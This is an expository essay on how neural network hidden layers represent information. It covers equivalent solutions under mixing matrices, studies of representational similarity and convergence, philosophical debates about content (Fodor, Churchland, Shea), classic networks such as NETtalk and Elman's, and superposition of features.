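Suppose a network adds two numbers. Its hidden layer copies them, so *h* = (*x*₁, *x*₂), and its output is *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂. Multiplying the hidden layer by *M* = [[1, 2], [0, 1]] changes it to (*x*₁ + 2*x*₂, *x*₂), and the output formula changes to *y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ to compensate. For the input (3, 4), the hidden layer is (3, 4) in the first network and (11, 4) in the second, but both output 7. The first hidden unit holds the first number in the original network, while no unit holds it in the second. It can still be recovered there by computing *h*₁ − 2*h*₂.

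Backpropagation computes whether a slightly higher or lower activation in each hidden unit would have reduced the loss, but the answer depends on the weights leading onward from the unit. If the target for (3, 4) were 8, the output of 7 would be too low. To reduce the loss, *h*₂ would have to be higher in the original network but lower in the mixed one, even though it is 4 in both.

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every solution that a linear network with one hidden layer can have. Mixing matrices alone don't produce all of these solutions, because a hidden layer can also carry information that the task doesn't need. In the adding network, *M* = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] gives the hidden layer (*x*₁ + *x*₂, *x*₂) and the output *y* = *h*₁. The second hidden unit has no effect on the output, so its incoming weights can take any values.

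The similarities between patterns can change, as well as the patterns themselves. Researchers often measure similarity by the dot product, which is found by multiplying two patterns unit by unit and adding up the results. In the original adding network, the inputs (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a dot product of 0, so they count as unrelated. In the network with hidden layer (*x*₁ + 2*x*₂, *x*₂), the same inputs produce the patterns (11, 4) and (−2, −3), which have a dot product of −34 and so count as opposed.

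Braun and colleagues gave an extreme example of this, using a task in which a network learns where items belong in a hierarchy. They chose weights that solved the task perfectly and arranged the items' hidden patterns in the shape of an elephant. They call such a representation task-agnostic because the similarities between its patterns depend on which solution the network has. In a task-specific representation, the training data determine all the similarities, so the patterns can differ between solutions only by rotation or reflection. Among their linear solutions, those with the smallest hidden activations and readout weights are task-specific, and for this task their similarities followed the hierarchy.

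They then asked what might push a network towards a task-specific solution. Resistance to noise in the weights does, but good performance on new data and resistance to noise in the inputs don't, because networks that compute the same function do equally well on both. Suppose each readout weight of the adding network is off by a small random amount. The hidden activations multiply these errors, so for the input (3, 4) the expected squared error is proportional to 3² + 4² = 25 in the original network and to 11² + 4² = 137 in the mixed one. A network that must keep working with slightly wrong weights therefore needs a hidden layer without needlessly large activations. Many training programs also penalise large weights, which may have a similar effect.

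### What nonlinear units change

Useful networks are rarely linear. Many use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which leave positive sums unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Because the function applies to each unit separately, the next layer can no longer always undo a mixing of the sums. If two units have the sums 3 and −4, their activations are 3 and 0. Mixing the sums first with the matrix [[1, 2], [0, 1]] turns them into −5 and −4, so both activations are 0 and no readout can recover the 3.

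A ReLU layer has far fewer exact symmetries than a linear layer. One can reorder the units, or double a unit's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights, without changing the network's output. Logistic units don't allow this rescaling, but reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights and bias turns an activation of 0.73 into 0.27. The next layer can compensate, much as a circuit can use a low voltage to stand for "true". Interpretability researchers say that a nonlinear layer has a privileged basis, meaning that the axes belonging to single units are special. This gives some reason to look at individual units, whereas in a linear network their axes would be no better than any others.

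Hidden activations can still vary widely without changing the outputs. For example, one can add a unit with arbitrary incoming weights and no outgoing ones, or split a unit into two copies that each have half the outgoing weight. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They then altered its hidden activations for 1,024 training images until these together resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted digit for any image in the training set. This took a special optimisation procedure, whereas ordinary training from small weights had produced hidden patterns whose similarities followed the ten digits. The experiment therefore shows that such a strange hidden layer is compatible with correct answers, but not that one should expect to find one.

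Two networks can also compute the same outputs in different ways, even if nobody designs them to. For example, exclusive or (XOR) is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A counting network can compute it with one hidden unit that is active when at least one input is true and another that is active when both are, by subtracting the second unit's activation from the first's. A comparing network has one hidden unit that is active when only the first input is true and another that is active when only the second is, and adds their activations.

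| Inputs | Counting network: "at least one", "both" | Comparing network: "only the first", "only the second" | Output of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The two hidden layers carry different information. The counting network has the same pattern for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so its hidden layer doesn't show which input was on. The comparing network has the same pattern for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Each layer loses a distinction that the other keeps, so nobody could translate either one into the other, even with unlimited computing power. Both networks give the same outputs, so the outputs don't show which network produced them. In practice, researchers have found two different algorithms in networks trained on modular addition.

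In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) call two hidden layers functionally similar for a task if they contain the same information about the right answer, and representationally similar if they contain the same information about the input. The two XOR networks are functionally similar but representationally different. Hidden layers can't be representationally similar but functionally different, because layers with the same information about the input must also have the same information about any answer that depends on the input.

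Information may be present in a hidden layer but hard to extract, so Almudévar and Ortega also define similarity relative to what an observer can do. The patterns (3, 4) and (11, 4) in the adding networks are equivalent if the observer may apply any linear map, because *M* turns one into the other for every input, but the two networks differ if the observer may only rotate. They tested the definitions on 58 image-recognition networks, with 12,459 comparisons between layers. Part of the test used stitching, which feeds one network's hidden activations through a small trained adapter into the later layers of another. Stitching often worked much better in one direction than in the other. It almost always preserved accuracy when the two layers had nearly identical representations, but it often did so even when the representations were quite different. The results may not carry over to language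 models, because all of these networks classified images and no comparison was made between different types of architecture.

### Two drawings of a skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every position produces the whole picture. Each hidden unit can also be drawn as a picture, by colouring every position according to the unit's activation there. Because these positions are the only inputs, this picture shows everything the unit does, which is rarely possible for a hidden unit.

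Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and chose the most interesting as parents. An evolutionary algorithm changed the weights of the networks that generated them and sometimes added units. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues took the network that generated it, kept its architecture, and replaced its weights with random ones. They then trained it to reproduce the skull using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method of adjusting weights in many small steps. The skull from the retrained network looks the same as the original.

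The hidden units of the two networks look very different. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, so both halves of the skull come from the same computation. Separate units correspond to the overall outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. Changing one weight opens the skull's mouth, and changing another makes it wink. In the SGD network, the hidden units form a disorderly patchwork, and symmetry appears only in the final output. Changing a weight there generally produces distortion rather than a recognisable change. Kumar and colleagues call the evolved network's internal organisation a unified factored representation and the SGD network's a fractured entangled representation. The second is fractured because the network handles a single regularity several times over, and entangled because things that should vary separately affect one another.

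The SGD network may contain the same orderly features in mixed form, just as the adding network with hidden layer (*x*₁ + 2*x*₂, *x*₂) still contains *x*₁. Kumar and colleagues respond to this objection by pointing out that many of the hidden pictures contain fine, arbitrary detail unrelated to a skull. They also report that the disorder remains when they use other axes or change many weights at once in random directions. This is persuasive if the mixing is a rotation. Lopsided mixing is harder to exclude this way, because it can itself make a network more sensitive to changes in its weights, as the figures 25 and 137 showed.

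Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models have similar defects, but the skull and a couple of other pictures are little evidence for that. One of their examples is GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Asked for the total of 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. Asked for the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. They infer that it used different procedures for the two kinds of object. It might instead have used one procedure and passed it a wrong number, and we can't tell which from the answers alone. Kumar and colleagues add that larger models may stop making such mistakes while remaining just as fractured inside. That is possible, so only evidence from inside the models could confirm their suspicion.

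Networks with the same outputs can respond differently to further training. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, built a network by hand to compute the absolute value |*x*| as the sum of ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*). They compared it with ReLU networks that had learned the same function from examples. Then they trained both kinds on positive inputs only, changing the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back twenty times. The hand-built network largely kept its original outputs for negative inputs, provided that the slope changed in small steps. The other networks forgot theirs much faster, and small steps didn't help. The evolved skull network also withstood this kind of retraining better than its SGD counterpart.

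The hand-built network lost its advantage when the new task ignored the symmetry. When trained towards a sawtooth curve, it forgot even more than the others, so an orderly hidden layer helps only with changes that suit its order. There can also be more than one good order. Lehman and Stanley note that between −1 and 1, the graph of |*x*| is also one tooth of a repeating triangle wave. A network could be well organised around either idea, and examples from that interval would fit both equally well.

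Engineers can gain more control over hidden activations by adding them to the loss. Lehman and Stanley did this by training new networks to match the distances between patterns in an orderly teacher network, which reduced forgetting. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes a learned penalty that encourages the kind of regular hidden patterns found in Picbreeder networks. Smolensky's remark is not strictly true of networks trained with such a loss, because the loss constrains the hidden layer. However, the loss rewards a regular arrangement, or one copied from another network, and doesn't specify what any pattern should stand for.

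### Do separately trained networks become alike?

Many different hidden layers can produce the same outputs, but training might still lead to only a few of them. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that large networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they differ in architecture, training data and purpose. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real things. On this view, images and sentences are like the shadows, and networks learn to represent the reality that produced them.

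They suggest three reasons for convergence. First, fewer kinds of hidden layer will work for a network that has to do many tasks. If the XOR networks also had to report which input was on, for example, the counting network's hidden layer would no longer work, but the comparing network's would. Second, larger networks should be more likely to find the best solution, if there is one. Third, training seems to favour simple solutions, especially in large networks, which would rule out most of the different hidden layers that give the same outputs.

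Huh and colleagues compared networks by their neighbours. For each item in a collection, they found the items with the most similar hidden patterns in each of two networks, then counted how many appeared on both lists. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on a wide range of tasks shared more neighbours with one another than the weaker ones did. Huh and colleagues also gave images from Wikipedia to vision networks and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours among the captions matched a vision network's neighbours among the images, even though many of the language models had never received an image.

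The highest agreement score between a vision network and a language network was only about 0.16, where 1 would mean identical lists of neighbours. With lists of ten, that means fewer than two neighbours are the same. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or real disagreement. The score is still well above chance, because two unrelated networks would share only about one neighbour in a hundred if the collection had 1,024 items.

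Chance is a bigger problem for other measures. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that some similarity scores rise with the number of units in a layer, even for unrelated patterns. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best match tends to be higher by chance. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, recalculated the scores, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

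Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. One popular measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities among all the items rather than just the nearest neighbours. Its scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability before the correction and 0.45 after it. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched the vision networks better on which items are close together, but not on how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a more modest "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on local neighbourhoods.

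Researchers still dispute whether the overall arrangement converges too. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the correction for picking the best pair of layers can itself remove the trend in CKA. If it does, the trend's disappearance isn't good evidence against global convergence. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that neighbour lists and CKA differ in more than scale, because neighbour lists record which points are near each other, while CKA also depends on distances. A gap between their results could therefore come from the difference in scale or from CKA's dependence on distances.

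High CKA scores may also have little to do with learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found an average CKA of 0.864 when the weights were still random, against 0.612 after training. Networks of similar design apparently process the same text in similar ways before they have learned anything, and training makes them less alike. A high CKA can therefore be misleading unless it is compared with the score for untrained networks, though this doesn't explain why a vision network and a language model should come to share neighbours. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", yet finds no consensus on what the networks are converging to. The growing agreement about neighbours looks real but modest, and the stronger claims are unproven.

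Convergence would not show that the hidden layers are well organised, either. Kumar and colleagues present their skull results as a challenge to the optimism behind the Platonic hypothesis, but the results and the hypothesis could both be right. Large networks trained by SGD might all end up with similar neighbours for each input and similar patchworks in their hidden layers.

### Similarity and content

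Even if two networks agreed completely, we could translate between their hidden activations without knowing what either set represents. The same limit applies when the agreement extends to human perception. Huh and colleagues derived one arrangement of colours from how colour words occur together in text and another from how colours occur together in photographs, and both roughly matched the way people perceive colours. These arrangements show how the colours relate to one another, but we know which point belongs to red only because we know which inputs produced it. The label therefore comes from the network's inputs, which observers could already interpret.

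Knowing which inputs produce an activation pattern doesn't settle what the pattern is about. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem to this question. Suppose dogs reliably cause a certain state, and a horse in bad light sometimes causes it too. The state misrepresents the horse if it is about dogs, but is correct both times if it is about dogs or horses in bad light. Comparing networks can't solve the problem, because two networks that both respond to the horse as they do to dogs will score as more similar whether or not that response is an error.

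Landau and Keren see the work of Gröger and colleagues as a sign that Fodor's problem has practical consequences. That inference seems weak, because Gröger and colleagues corrected for accidental resemblance between networks, and Fodor's problem would remain even if the resemblance were perfect and not accidental.

A more practical limitation is that similarity scores don't measure what the rest of the network does with a pattern. If two networks both have hidden activations (3, 4), one might add them and output 7, while the other subtracts the second from the first and outputs −1. Any similarity measure will still give the two hidden layers a perfect score. In simulations with linear networks, Braun and colleagues found that how well one hidden layer predicted another depended mainly on whether the representations were task-specific or task-agnostic, and much less on whether the networks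 computed the same function. Landau and Keren therefore recommend studying how later parts of a network use a state, which requires following its effects through the network as well as comparing it with states elsewhere.

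## Can content belong to a pattern across many units?

The word "hen" stands for an animal, though none of its letters does. Similarly, a hidden unit might represent nothing on its own but still help to represent something as part of a pattern. The content would then belong to an activation pattern over a whole layer, or to a region of activation space that contains many similar patterns. Ramsey, Stich and Garon reply that such patterns don't last, but this is an objection only to treating them as standing beliefs.

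One attraction of this idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that similar items can have similar patterns. The pattern for cats can resemble the pattern for dogs, so the pattern itself carries some information about what it stands for. Nothing in the printed word "cat" shows that cats are more like dogs than like trains, and the same is true of a code with one unit for each item.

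### Vowels and consonants in NETtalk

NETtalk, a network that learned to read English aloud, received seven letters at a time and produced a code for the sound of the middle one. It had 203 input units, 80 hidden units and 26 output units. After training on a text of about a thousand words, it gave the right sound for about 95 per cent of the letters in that text and 78 per cent of the letters in a new one.

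Sejnowski and Rosenberg used cluster analysis to study the hidden layer. The training words contained 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as "c" with the sound it has in "cat". They averaged the hidden patterns for each pairing, which gave them 79 points in an 80-dimensional activation space. They then joined the closest points into groups, and the closest groups into larger ones, until all the points belonged to one tree. The main division in the tree was between vowels and consonants, and smaller branches held related letters and sounds.

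According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, vowels and consonants each had a characteristic pattern across all the hidden units. No hidden unit was reserved for vowels. Networks that started from different random weights ended up with quite different weights but much the same tree, so the grouping didn't depend on what any particular unit did.

The output code makes this result less surprising. It described vowels by features such as tongue height, and consonants largely by other features, such as where the mouth blocks the air. The training targets therefore already separated vowels from consonants, although they did not require the hidden layer to do the same. Averaging may also make the division look cleaner than it was, because the averages of two groups can be far apart even if many of the individual patterns overlap.

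### Grammar in Elman's network

In a 1990 experiment, Elman trained a network to predict the next word in sentences of two or three words. Each word's input code was a list of 0s with a single 1, so all pairs of words had equally similar codes. The hidden patterns still grouped into nouns and verbs, and the nouns into animate and inanimate, with people and animals in separate groups. The network could only have learned these categories from where the words occurred in the sentences.

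"Window" is a noun in both "The window broke" and "The boy broke the window", but it is the subject of the first sentence and the object of the second. In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman (1991) therefore asked whether hidden patterns could also represent a word's role in a sentence. He used the network with the 23-item vocabulary. Its grammar allowed relative clauses inside relative clauses and required verbs to agree with their subjects.

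The network had a simple memory: after each word, the program copied the hidden activations into a set of context units, which fed back into the hidden layer along with the next word. Suppose the network has received "boy who boys chase". The main verb must be singular to agree with "boy", although the nearest noun is plural. The current input is just "chase", and the only trace of the earlier words is in the context units. A network that reliably predicts a singular verb here, and a plural one after "boys who boys chase", must therefore have kept track in its hidden patterns of whether the first noun was singular or plural.

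To see how it did so, Elman used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in activation space along which the patterns vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. These directions are the components, and a pattern's position along each one is its dot product with that direction. The second component separated sentences with singular main subjects from those with plural ones. Other components distinguished verbs that need an object from verbs that can't have one, or changed with how deeply a relative clause was embedded.

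These labels are less secure than the conclusion that the hidden patterns carry grammatical number. The network's 70 hidden units gave 70 components, and Elman chose ones that clearly showed a grammatical distinction. The components also have to be at right angles to one another, while the distinctions the network uses might not be. But the information about number had to be somewhere in the hidden layer, because the first noun could affect the main verb only through that layer.

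### What remains when the cup is taken away

If a pattern stands for a cup with coffee in it, we can ask which part of the pattern stands for the coffee. Smolensky called the activations of single units subsymbols. He held that many subsymbols function together as one ordinary symbol, and that each corresponds to something finer than the concepts we normally use to describe a subject. In a reply to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, two leading critics of connectionism, he illustrated this with a table of features much like the following.

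| Feature | Cup with coffee | Cup without coffee | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright container | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Porcelain curved surface | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Finger-sized handle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Burnt odour | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Subtracting the pattern for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup of coffee leaves a pattern for coffee as it is found in a cup. If we subtract the pattern for an empty can from the pattern for a can of coffee, the remainder is more likely to include dry brown granules than hot liquid. If we add the cup remainder in the table to the pattern for an empty glass, the result represents a glass of hot brown liquid touching porcelain, even though the glass is not porcelain.

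Smolensky concluded that coffee has a family of similar patterns, and that the larger pattern has parts only in an approximate sense. One could average the family and call the result the pattern for coffee, just as researchers who treat features as directions in activation space often average over many examples. But the average would represent coffee as partly liquid and partly granular, which is slightly wrong for both the coffee in the cup and the coffee in the can.

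Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by supposing that both thoughts contain the same parts in a different arrangement. A widely used test for such parts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Tim van Gelder, is that producing the whole must also produce the parts, as writing "John loves Mary" involves writing "John". The coffee pattern nearly passes, since the three units that remain after the subtraction are also active in the full pattern. But another whole contains a different coffee pattern, and Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation requires parts that stay the same, as the word "John" does in both sentences.

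The word "red" also describes different colours in "red hair" and "red wine", but it is spelled the same way in both. In Smolensky's scheme, the pattern of activity that represents coffee changes along with the content. An observer who has found the pattern for coffee in a cup therefore doesn't know exactly what pattern to look for when the coffee is in a can.

The example also depends on each unit already standing for something, such as a burnt odour. Smolensky could stipulate what each unit stands for, but nobody labels the hidden units of a trained network.

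### Position without axes

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that the content of a pattern depends on its position in activation space, a view called state-space semantics. In his early versions, the space had one axis for each unit, each axis stood for some fine-grained property, and a pattern represented a particular combination of these properties.

Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that people's brains presumably differ in how many neurons they have and how those neurons connect. If one network has the hidden pattern (0.9, 0.1) and another has (0.2, 0.9, 0.5), the patterns are positions in different spaces, and it isn't clear what it would mean for them to be the same. Fodor and Lepore later compared an extra unit to an extra condition. Being wet and drinkable is not the same as being wet, drinkable and H₂O. On their view, a pattern in a space with an additional dimension likewise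 can't have the same content as one in a space without it, which would mean that two people with different numbers of neurons could never share a thought.

In 1998, Churchland changed his account so that a point's content depends on its "spatial position relative to all of the other contentful points" and on its causal relations to stable features of the environment (quoted in Shea 2003, *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*). Similarly, we can describe where a village is by its distances from other villages, which, unlike its grid reference, don't depend on how someone drew the map.

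The change relied on a method for comparing networks. Laakso and Cottrell had presented it at a conference in *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998), and they described it more fully in 2000. They trained networks to sort 627 colour samples from the *Munsell Book of Color*, a standard catalogue, into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each network used one of four input codes, with 96, 12, 5 or 1 input units, and had between 1 and 10 hidden units and five output units.

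Once a network classified most samples correctly, Laakso and Cottrell stopped training it, presented all the samples again and recorded the hidden patterns. They then calculated the distance between every two patterns (196,251 distances for 627 samples) and ranked the distances from smallest to largest. They compared two networks by comparing their rankings. For example, three samples might produce the patterns (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9) in one network, and (0.2, 0.9, 0.5), (0.3, 0.9, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1, 0.5) in another. The rankings match, because in both networks the first and second patterns are closest together and the first and third are farthest apart.

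| Samples | Distance with two hidden units | Distance with three hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Crimson and scarlet | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Scarlet and navy | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Crimson and navy | 1.13 | 1.06 |

The distances differ, but their order is the same in both networks. Guttman's point alienation, the statistic Laakso and Cottrell used, is +1 when the orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The networks can be compared even though they have different numbers of hidden units, because each distance is a single number whatever the size of the layer.

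All comparisons between trained networks produced high scores, except those involving networks with only one or two hidden units. Shea adds that Laakso and Cottrell did not get high scores when they compared the input patterns across codes, so the agreement between networks did not simply come from the inputs.

However, the colour networks were a favourable case, because they all learned from the same samples and the same five labels. Networks that merely grouped the reds in one place and the blues in another would already have many similar distances between samples, and Shea suspects that these hidden layers did little more than begin sorting the samples by output label.

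Neuroscientists have since adopted the same idea. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) used it to compare computer models with brains, where nobody can match each model unit to a channel in a brain recording. But Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues attribute some contradictory findings in that field to researchers treating similar distances as evidence of a similar mechanism.

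### How much of the objection survives

Laakso and Cottrell's results answer the objection that networks of different sizes can't be compared. Fodor and Lepore also argued that it makes no sense to speak of similar contents unless contents could also be identical. Shea accepts this but thinks the condition is easy to meet. Two networks with the same design and starting weights, trained on the same samples in the same order, would have a score of exactly +1, so identical contents are possible, though they may be rare in practice.

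That is a fair reply, but even a perfect similarity score wouldn't show what the shared content is, because the score leaves out causal relations to the environment, which are also part of Churchland's formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a traditional theory of meaning must also say what words refer to and derive a sentence's truth conditions from its parts. Similarity alone doesn't seem to do either. Many connectionists reply that they don't want a traditional theory, but they then need another account of when a pattern misrepresents something.

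Francisco Calvo Garzón raised a different problem in 2003. Two people know different things about their grandmothers, such as their names, looks and characters. If all this knowledge affects where each person's pattern for "grandmother" lies, the positions will differ a good deal, and the measured similarity will be low even though both people are thinking of grandmothers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no answer to this in Churchland's work and notes that many other theories of meaning have the same problem.

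Shea uses the distances between patterns to identify which patterns belong together as one vehicle, but he does not treat those distances as part of what the vehicle means. Two networks can therefore share a content even if the patterns that carry it are positioned differently relative to other patterns in each network. A high score on Laakso and Cottrell's measure is good evidence that two networks with clustered patterns have the same contents, but a low score does not show that their contents differ, because the same contents may be arranged differently.

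### Clusters as vehicles

Fodor also pressed connectionists to say what their distributed representations are distributed over. If the answer is neurons, he thought, they are only describing how the brain implements a mind. If it is further representations, they have gone back to the old idea of building complex concepts out of simple ones. In *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, Shea replies that a representation can be distributed over units that represent nothing. A unit's activation always correlates with something, but correlation alone does not make it a representation.

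Shea's example is the 96-unit input code in the colour experiment. The code consisted of twelve measurements of reflected light, each written as an eight-digit binary number. Shea finds it hard to see a single digit as representing anything. That claim is too strong for the first digit of each number, which shows whether the measurement is in the upper half of the range. It is much more plausible for the last digit, which shows only whether the measurement is odd or even.

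Shea proposes that the vehicles of content in hidden layers are clusters of activation patterns. To find them, one runs the training samples through the trained network, keeps those it classifies correctly, and groups the hidden patterns that lie close together and far from the rest. He compares the clusters to voltage ranges in a digital computer, where any voltage from 0 to 1.4 volts might count as a 0 and any higher voltage as a 1. Exact activations may matter as little as exact voltages, though he allows for finer distinctions within a cluster if later layers use them.

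On Shea's rule, when an input produces a pattern in a cluster, the network represents that input as having a certain property. The cluster's samples share this property, it distinguishes them from the samples in other clusters, and it is relevant to what the outputs represent. NETtalk's hidden layer would thus represent some letters as vowels and others as consonants, because that distinction helps in working out the sounds.

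Shea speaks of content because trained networks often handle new inputs correctly. Suppose NETtalk receives a word from outside its training set and pronounces it well. The word's hidden patterns fall into the old clusters because its letters share a relevant property with the old ones. To explain the success, we have to mention that property, which belongs to letters and sounds and not to activations. Shea claims content only for networks that meet all these conditions, and leaves it to experiments to find out how many do.

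He illustrates the opposite case with a well-known story about a network that learned to pick out photographs with camouflaged tanks but failed completely on new ones. The tank photographs were all taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon, and the network had learned to tell them apart by the light. Nobody published the experiment, so it is no stronger as evidence than an invented example, but it shows what the wrong property would be.

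This account offers answers to Stich's questions about when hidden patterns begin to represent and when they misrepresent. They begin to represent when training has produced clusters, since Shea holds that NETtalk had no relevant ones while its weights were still random. They misrepresent when an input produces a pattern in a cluster but lacks the cluster's property. If the "y" in an unfamiliar word stands for a vowel but produces a pattern in the consonant cluster, the hidden layer misrepresents it. The output will usually be wrong too, though it might be right by luck. The account therefore gives us a standard for when a hidden state is mistaken, which we lacked for a single unit with an activation of 0.73.

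The standard comes from the outputs. Shea acknowledges that a cluster's content derives from the outputs' content, and so from the modeller who chose the targets. He suggests that evolution could fill the modeller's role for brains.

The rule also doesn't select a single property on its own. All the samples in a cluster of red things also share the property of being red or green, which Shea excludes because it doesn't figure in laws of nature or causal explanations. He leaves it to metaphysics to determine which properties do. Even then, more than one candidate can remain. The letters in NETtalk's vowel cluster are mostly *a*, *e*, *i*, *o* and *u*, and they mostly stand for vowel sounds. Both properties are relevant to pronunciation. Checking where "y" falls in "myth" and in "yes" could favour one reading over the other, but the rule doesn't determine what to conclude if the letter falls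 somewhere in between.

### A network without clusters

Shea's account works best when there are gaps between the hidden patterns, but some networks handle new inputs perfectly without such gaps. Lehman and Stanley's hand-built network for |*x*| is a simple example. It has one hidden unit for ReLU(*x*) and another for ReLU(−*x*). The input 0.5 produces the hidden pattern (0.5, 0), the input −0.5 produces (0, 0.5), and the two activations add up to 0.5 in both cases. If the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the hidden patterns fill two straight lines that meet at (0, 0), with no gap at which to divide them.

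The natural division is between positive and negative inputs, which the network processes through different units. Grouping patterns by closeness doesn't recover this division. The inputs 0.01 and −0.01 produce patterns only 0.014 apart, while 0.01 and 1 produce patterns 0.99 apart, so a clustering program would group 0.01 with −0.01 long before grouping it with 1.

Shea mentions a refinement that measures distances by how much they affect the next layer. It doesn't help here, because the output is a plain sum and responds equally to small changes everywhere. He also suggests using principal components where clusters overlap or combine, and extends this to recurrent networks like Elman's. But any set of components can be replaced with others that describe the same points equally well, so he requires most components to pass through regions where patterns cluster, which is impossible in a network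 without clusters.

These points weaken Shea's argument that clusters are the right vehicles in general, but they do not refute his narrower claim that clusters have content if they exist and explain a network's success. He argues that the next layer treats similar patterns similarly whatever its weights are, and that nothing else guarantees similar treatment. But a trained network has particular weights, and with these the next layer can treat distant patterns alike. The patterns for 1 and −1 are as far apart as any in the |*x*| network, and both lead to the output 1.

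In this network's hidden layer, the direction in which a pattern lies from (0, 0) distinguishes positive from negative inputs, whether or not there are gaps between the patterns. If we removed all the inputs between −0.9 and 0.9, the remaining patterns would form two clusters, one for positive and one for negative numbers, and they would have content under the rule, although no weight had changed. It would be odd to say that the layer represents nothing and merely performs a calculation just because the inputs happen to include numbers in that range.

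## What do present methods find in hidden activations?

Most present methods look for directions in activation space, like those that separated positive from negative inputs in the network for |*x*|. Researchers say a direction represents a feature, a property such as being plural or mentioning a bridge. They often call the direction itself a feature too. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) warns that this confuses a representation's content with its vehicle.

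### Three features in two units

A layer can represent more features than it has units if the features' directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Suppose a network with only two hidden units has to track whether a text is in French, whether it mentions a bridge and whether it contains an unclosed bracket. It can use three directions, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for French, (−0.5, 0.87) for bridges and (−0.5, −0.87) for brackets. The hidden pattern is the sum of the directions for the features present. To recover a feature, an output unit takes the dot product of the pattern with that feature's direction and applies a ReLU. Any two of the directions have a dot product of −0.5, so each feature present lowers the dot products for the other two by 0.5.

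| Features present | Hidden pattern | Dot products (French, bridge, bracket) | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Bridge | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| French, bridge | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the network recovers it perfectly, because the ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero. When two are present, it recovers each at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. The scheme therefore works well only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. If each feature is present in one text in ten, independently of the others, the expected squared error over the three outputs is 0.0165. A network that reserves one unit for French and one for bridges, and always outputs 0 for brackets, has an error of 0.1.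 If each feature is present in half of all texts, superposition is slightly worse, with an error of 0.56 compared with 0.5.

Each of the two hidden units is hard to interpret alone because it responds to unrelated things. The first has an activation of 1 for French and −0.5 for a bridge or a bracket, while the second has 0 for French, 0.87 for a bridge and −0.87 for a bracket. Taken together, the two activations represent French, a bridge and a bracket as three directions 120 degrees apart.

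In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce a list of features after squeezing it through a layer with fewer units than features. When the features were common, the networks kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, the networks stored more of them than they had units, often in directions that formed a regular shape such as a triangle or a pentagon.

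Large layers can represent many more features. Two random directions in a layer of 4,096 units typically have a dot product of only about 0.016, so the layer can hold far more than 4,096 directions that barely interfere with one another. The small overlaps still add up if many features are present at once, so sparsity matters here too.

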